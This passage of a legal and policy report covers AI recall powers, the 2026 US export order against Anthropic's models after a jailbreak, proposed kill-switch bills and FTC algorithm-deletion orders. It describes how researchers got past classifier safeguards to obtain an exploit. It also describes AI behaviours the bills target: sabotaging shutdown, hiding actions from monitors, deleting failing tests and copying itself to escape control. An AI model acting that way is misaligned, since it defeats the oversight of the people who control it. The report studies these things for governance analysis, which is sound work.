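- Brindle-2 stays online for everyone else, including Oakwell and any rival of Tansy's with an equally careless chatbot. The authority would need a separate case against the rival.
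- Tansy keeps its account with Brindle, unless Brindle closes it, and can build a different product on the same model.
- Brindle Chat is unaffected, and the Spanish authority could not have touched it anyway.
- Users still have the images they saved.

If Tansy had downloaded Brindle-1, the older open-weight model, and trained it on nude photographs, recalling the chatbot would not by itself delete the altered model from Tansy's computers.

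The order covers only the chatbot because Article 79 applies to AI systems, not models. The ban that Tansy broke also applies only to systems. Under Recital 12, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to make such images, so Brindle has not broken it merely by training a model that can make them.

There are good reasons for this. Brindle's other customers may use the model safely, and Tansy chose to sell a chatbot without a filter, so cutting off Oakwell's schools to stop Tansy would be hard to justify. The arrangement works less well when the fault lies in the model. If Brindle-2's output gets past almost any filter its customers add, authorities would have to act against each chatbot separately, with a new evaluation and deadline each time, unless the Commission acted on the model.

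The Spanish authority would have trouble learning whether the fault lies in the model. When national authorities cannot get information about a model themselves, they can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. But that procedure covers only investigations of high-risk systems, and Tansy's chatbot is not high-risk. The authority could still ask Brindle, or alert the AI Office informally.

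### Orders so far

No withdrawal or recall order against an AI system under Articles 79 to 83 had become public by 6 December 2026. This is weak evidence about how willing authorities are to use these powers, because the Article 79 procedure had applied for only four months, the high-risk rules had not started, and the ban on sexual images was four days old. The best-known case involving such images, which users made with the Grok chatbot, arose before the ban applied. An authority may also have persuaded a company to fix or remove a system without a formal order, and the public might not know.

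## What happened when the United States ordered a frontier model restricted?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The government used export law, which controls what American companies may send abroad, and never ordered a recall. No European authority has yet publicly ordered a model or chatbot off the market.

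### The release and the flaw

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and redirected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

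Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. Anyone who found a way round them (a jailbreak) might get some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one, and Anthropic warned that preventing them completely was probably impossible.

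The jailbreak that caused the dispute was narrower. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report before 12 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar report by Politico that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

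### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement took effect at once and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it and did not explain why it was necessary.

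Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, because the department informs one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one confidentially, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a role in reviewing a licence application from Anthropic, but none of them had to approve the letter that made the application necessary.

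### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's order restricted both models, but Americans in the United States could still lawfully use them. Export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are, and any company incorporated outside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so Anthropic had to bar, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago. Because the order also covered exports to every destination, Anthropic probably had to bar an American using Fable 5 in Paris too.

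An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is but does not reveal citizenship. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Verification is even harder when another company builds a product on the model. If Brindle received such a letter, it would have to know the citizenship of every pupil who used Oakwell's homework helper, although only Oakwell deals with the schools. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, the safe course for Anthropic was to shut out everybody.

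Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours and left its other models running. Commerce had ordered a restriction, but it led to a worldwide withdrawal and recall. A few weeks' notice might have changed that, because Anthropic could perhaps have checked its business customers' identities first. But according to Sacks, the administration had already asked Anthropic to pull the model if it would not fix it, so officials may not have minded the wider effect.

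The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that restricting staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### How access returned

Anthropic held virtual meetings with officials, and its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The company also trained a new classifier to block the method in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

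On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from his second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restriction on Fable 5 did not change.

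So the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This is less strange under export law than under product safety law, because export officials mainly consider who will receive an item. Commerce could examine a list of 100 organisations, but not every member of the public.

Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

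He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists what Anthropic agreed to in exchange:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked;
- to help develop standards for future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published more detailed promises the same day. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research.

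Most of these promises concern future models, so they go well beyond the flaw that started the dispute. It is unclear whether any of them is legally binding. Commerce can attach enforceable conditions to an export licence, but Lutnick removed the need for a licence instead of granting one. If Anthropic broke a promise, the department's most obvious response would be to send another letter.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, and later through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so it apparently did not consider itself free to supply them all at once.

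### How serious was the flaw?

The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and described CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the flaw, but those reports rest on anonymous sources.

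Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

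If those results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. The results are the best evidence in the dispute, but they come from the company whose product was at stake.

The government could still argue that the bypass mattered more than what the researchers got from it. Someone had defeated the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and a better method might have reached more dangerous material. Anthropic's reply is that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the researchers got only into that margin. That is plausible, and CAISI's reported opinion of the safeguards supports it. But Anthropic had also said that some narrow jailbreaks could be harmful and that universal ones would probably appear eventually, so officials had reason to want to test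 the safeguards again. The claim that they needed to stop the service during those tests is much harder to defend, especially as the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 before its release.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had similarly proposed that the government be able to stop a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that a government must be able to block models in extraordinary cases but should apply the same clear rules to every company.

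There were some grounds for suspecting favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. But Commerce dropped the controls in less than three weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard, which fits a safety dispute better than a campaign to punish the company.

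### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1)** of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b)** of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under that Act, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

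Commerce can use export controls against a chatbot only if export law covers the model and letting a person use it counts as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reprinted by Mondaq, calls both positions novel.

The regulations cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights are the part of a model that most easily fits that definition. The Biden administration put weights under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule a few months later. People who use a model through an app or an API never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Lutnick instead applied the licence requirement to the models themselves. He did not identify any item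 whose development, production or use requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might be the technology. Working instructions for a cyberattack, for example, could be information needed to use an attack tool that export law already controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers, most of which did not yet exist.

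The government's position on access is weaker still. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer who uses software remotely in the cloud does not receive an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it sent the letter. In 2016 it also explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but does not see the model's weights or code.

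Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to Claude. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the human-readable source code. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good argument about the text of the regulations but a less convincing one about risk, since distillation is common enough that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier against it.

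In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, but this doesn't settle whether BIS has it, because legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt.

Even if using a model is an export, it is hard to see how section 744.22 could justify a ban on every foreigner. The section concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter treated a Canadian programmer the same as a Russian spy. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Commerce's best defence would be that it could not trust the safeguards and that Anthropic could not tell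 which users were spies. But a spy who can pass as a Canadian can probably pass as an American, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

Anthropic could also object that the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, a defence Harvard Law Review considers plausible. The Treasury might instead have restricted the models under sanctions law, which already covers some cloud services. The review considers that route even less legally secure, partly because sanctions law does not allow the government to control "informational materials".

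### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, filed the first known lawsuit against the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, D.C., naming Lutnick among the defendants. Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had been building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Anthropic is not a party to the case, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

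Legion argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard that he feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (*AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

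No ruling in the case had become public by 6 December 2026. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. Legion could reply that the government still claims the power to impose such controls again, citing the rights Lutnick reserved on 26 June. Unless a court rules, companies will not know whether such an order is lawful.

### OpenAI's limited release

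According to Mayer Brown, a developer it does not name announced on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The developer had shown the government what the models could do and told officials who the partners were. The description fits OpenAI and its GPT-5.6 models. Axios reported at the time that the government had reviewed OpenAI's model, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable.

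The developer called this a short-term step towards making the models more widely available within weeks. It said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process under the president's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation on new models.

No public report mentions a licence requirement for OpenAI, so this was formally the company's own decision. But OpenAI made it two weeks after a rival lost two models overnight, reportedly because the rival had refused a request to pull one of them. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that avoided the route in the executive order. After that warning, it is hard to see a government request as purely voluntary.

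### The Pentagon's purchasing ban

The Pentagon's order in its separate dispute with Anthropic restricts the models much less. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. This is a purchasing ban, so contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and everyone else can use it as before.

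Hegseth relied on two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under a military procurement law, which requires a risk from an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

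On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court overturns the September decision, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work.

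## Which American laws would let a government shut down a model?

No federal statute in force expressly lets an official switch off a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead, on legal grounds that no court has yet tested. Some states have passed laws on frontier models. Since July, members of Congress have proposed bills that would give the government a shutdown power or require companies to keep their own shutdown mechanism.

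### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. A federal bill described below would override parts of all three. The affected duties concern transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

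California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. If a company breaks these duties, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. If Brindle lost control of Brindle-2 and didn't report it, for example, California could seek a penalty, but SB 53 gives no official the power to order the model offline.

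Laws about reports and audits are generally a poor basis for a shutdown. Even where a state can ask a judge for an injunction (a court order to obey the law), the judge would most naturally order the developer to file the missing report or admit the auditor, and the model could stay online throughout.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a way to shut a model down completely in place before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

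### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives officials an early look at new models but no power to stop one. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, divides the order into three main parts. Section 2 covers the security of government networks and critical infrastructure, and section 4 directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime that uses AI.

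Section 3 of the executive order sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and officials will use the results to decide which are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Arnold & Porter describes this as the first time the federal government has entered the development process before such models reach the public.

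According to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, developers still choose whether to report safety risks to the government. If government tests showed that Brindle's next model was dangerous, officials could ask Brindle to delay its release. If Brindle refused, they would need a separate legal power to compel it, such as export law, which Commerce officials have already used.

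The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might persuade a company to withdraw a model, but the accord does not give the government the power to order a withdrawal.

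### Two bills that would let officials act

Two House bills would give the federal government power over dangerous models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Both bills date from 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

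The table compares the emergency powers in the two bills as introduced. It draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and on the summary by Trahan's office.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary |
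| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Coverage | Systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, which the secretary can renew |
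| How a company can object | Reconsideration by the secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | A fast hearing, then the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful defiance is a crime |

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The Act would first require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to issue rules for this within 90 days of enactment. Each covered company would need the technical means to stop its system from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Breaking these rules could cost a company $2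 million a day.

CISA would have to consider milder measures than a full shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. If Brindle-2 started misbehaving, Oakwell's schools might have a less capable homework helper for a few weeks instead of none.

The emergency power depends on the definition of a covered incident, which has four parts:

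- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

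Incidents during structured testing do not count, which limits the bill's effect on models that a company has not released.

Only the second part requires harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover a programming assistant that deletes failed tests instead of fixing the program. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so deleting tests should not lead to a shutdown. But the company would struggle to argue that no incident had occurred.

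The definition fits human misuse less well. The jailbreak that led to the June export order had caused no deaths or large losses, and Fable 5 was following its users' instructions. To apply the definition, officials would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. They could have argued this, but the definition seems to have been written for systems that disobey.

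After an order, the company must tell users about it, confirm that it has complied, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. The Act therefore provides for switching a model off but not for destroying it. Officials would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order.

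The fines are large enough to affect a company's decision. The EU could fine Brindle at most €60 million for refusing to recall Brindle-2. A company that defied an order under the Kill Switch Act could owe more than that in less than a week, though the secretary would have to offer it a hearing before imposing the penalty.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk's tracking page, *HR9917*, lists 11 cosponsors as of 5 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse. If the bill lapses, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and will control the chamber from January.

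### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mostly about transparency and audits, but section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary must first find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The secretary can act before the model has done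 any of these things.

"Imminent" means present or impending, so the secretary can act before anyone is hurt. If Brindle-2 were guiding amateurs through attacks on hospitals, the Kill Switch Act would probably require ten deaths or $100 million in damage first. The FRONTIER Act would require evidence that even greater harm was coming.

The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the secretary can issue the order first. At the hearing, the secretary has the burden of justifying the order. Every order must list the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger passes.

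Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation with continuing access to their records. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. Brindle, with a turnover of €2 billion a year, would be exempt if it had spent less than $10 billion on AI, and Commerce might then have to rely on Brindle's own reports.

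Commerce may raise the bill's 10^26 threshold by regulation but may not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials will need a new statute to cover them. CISA would have more freedom under the Kill Switch Act, since it must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", so an agency could not avoid the hearing by using another law for the same purpose. But it might not have stopped the June export order, because Commerce based that order on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could describe the danger in the same way and avoid section 8.

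This bill might also have weakened one of Anthropic's best arguments in June, when the company showed that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The bill's exception for publicly accessible information requires a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic could still have relied on its claim that the vulnerabilities were already known.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to set one national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would leave in place both general laws and rules for companies that only use AI.

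Trahan changed her position on that point in November. Broadband Breakfast reports that her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones. No bill text had followed a week later. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than Congress. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It has not come to a vote.

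### The AI Emergency Button Act and other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was worried that an AI system able to improve itself might escape human control. His bill would let companies decide when to use the switch, so it would not allow the government to order a shutdown if a company disagreed.

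On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Eight days later Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

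Another group of senators was considering a stronger power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that their September draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to ban the development of superintelligence. Under such a ban, somebody would have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, but no official would need to find that a particular model was dangerous.

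### Arguments for a statutory power

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that companies can't be relied on to have a working switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut one down when it slips out of control. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where engineers build them in before an accident. The Act would require much the same of AI companies.

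Another reason is that the government has already shut a model down without such a law. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. A good statute could therefore limit the government as well as strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act does more to limit it, through time limits, a hearing and a restriction on other routes. The Kill Switch Act would leave the export route as it is.

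### Who decides, what stops and on what proof

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bills answer some of these questions, with varying success.

Nobody is an obvious choice to decide whether to shut down a model. A company understands its own model and can act within minutes, but it would lose customers by doing so. It may also not know there is a problem, as Virkkunen admitted about companies' own agents. Officials don't have that commercial conflict, but the June order led some people to suspect political favouritism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such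 a law quickly against cyber intrusions and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways.

The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act are a reasonable answer to the fear of abuse. Those in the Kill Switch Act are weaker because the official who issued the order would also be the first to review it, and the order could last indefinitely. The requirement to consult two other officials and report to Congress helps a little, but neither step can end a bad order.

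It is less clear what a kill switch would stop. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, by Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its tasks and memory. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to a rival's. Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop an agent. The Kill Switch Act covers only a company's own systems. Cutting off the best model could still weaken a rogue agent by leaving it with a worse one, but it would do little against an agent that had copied itself onto other computers with a model it could run there.

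A shutdown also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, told ITPro that businesses could lose whole workflows overnight. Customers may be badly prepared for smaller failures too. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time. The Kill Switch Act requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the emergency provision requires only a proportionate response.

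The Kill Switch Act lets an official act only after an incident, which is easier to prove than a prediction but may come too late. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act on a forecast, so a company could lose months of business because the forecast was wrong. Neither bill specifies how strong the evidence must be before an order, though the FRONTIER Act makes the secretary defend the evidence at a hearing. A combination would probably work better, with short orders allowed on early evidence and longer ones only after the government has proved its case.

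Thierer also argues that the Hugging Face break-in did not show a need for a mandatory kill switch, because by most accounts the system did what it had been directed to do. He may be right about that incident, but it did not prompt the bill. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, sees more value in a minimum. He told ITPro that customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of on companies' claims, though a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself. Thierer's worry would be stronger if companies already competed on their ability to shut models down, but Steinhauser complains that nothing guarantees they have that ability.

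Trump could veto any of these bills. In September he dismissed AI leaders' appeals for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned the same month against rushing AI legislation.

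## When has the Federal Trade Commission ordered algorithms destroyed?

In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission began using existing laws to order companies to delete algorithms. It relied on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and, in one case described here, on a children's privacy law. Most of the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far this power extends.

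The algorithms were much narrower than a chatbot's model. One predicted people's personalities from their Facebook activity, and others recognised faces.

### Why deleting the data may not be enough

If Brindle had to delete only its stolen medical records, it could go on selling the model it had trained on them.

The FTC used to let companies keep technology that they had improved with the data at issue. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, recalled two such settlements, which the commissioners had approved by three votes to two. One concerned children's data at Google and YouTube, and the other concerned face recognition at Facebook. Chopra had voted against the first, arguing in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that illegally harvesting children's data had brought Google quick profits and strengthened its long-term dominance.

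Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair in 2021, justified the new approach by comparing it to the agency's routine practice of making companies give up money they earned through deceptive marketing. She argued that the same principle could apply to what companies build with people's data. The law firm Weil (2021), which quotes her, likens the approach to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which generally stops American prosecutors from using evidence that police found through an illegal search.

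The FTC also had a practical reason to order algorithms destroyed, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Everalbum, the photo app company whose case Chopra was discussing, paid no penalty. If the FTC had ordered it to delete only the photos, it would have lost very little by breaking the law.

### The legal basis

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Act lets the FTC order a company to stop them. *Opinion of the Commission*, the 2019 decision against Cambridge Analytica written by Commissioner Noah Phillips, contains the fullest explanation of how this power extends to ordering the deletion of algorithms. Phillips cited Supreme Court rulings that an FTC order can go beyond the exact practice the agency has caught to prevent similar violations.

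Those rulings support a ban on future lies more clearly than they support ordering a company to destroy something it already has. Phillips offered no separate argument for deleting algorithms. The FTC could argue that a company profits from its deception as long as it uses the algorithm. That argument is plausible, but no company in the four cases below litigated it.

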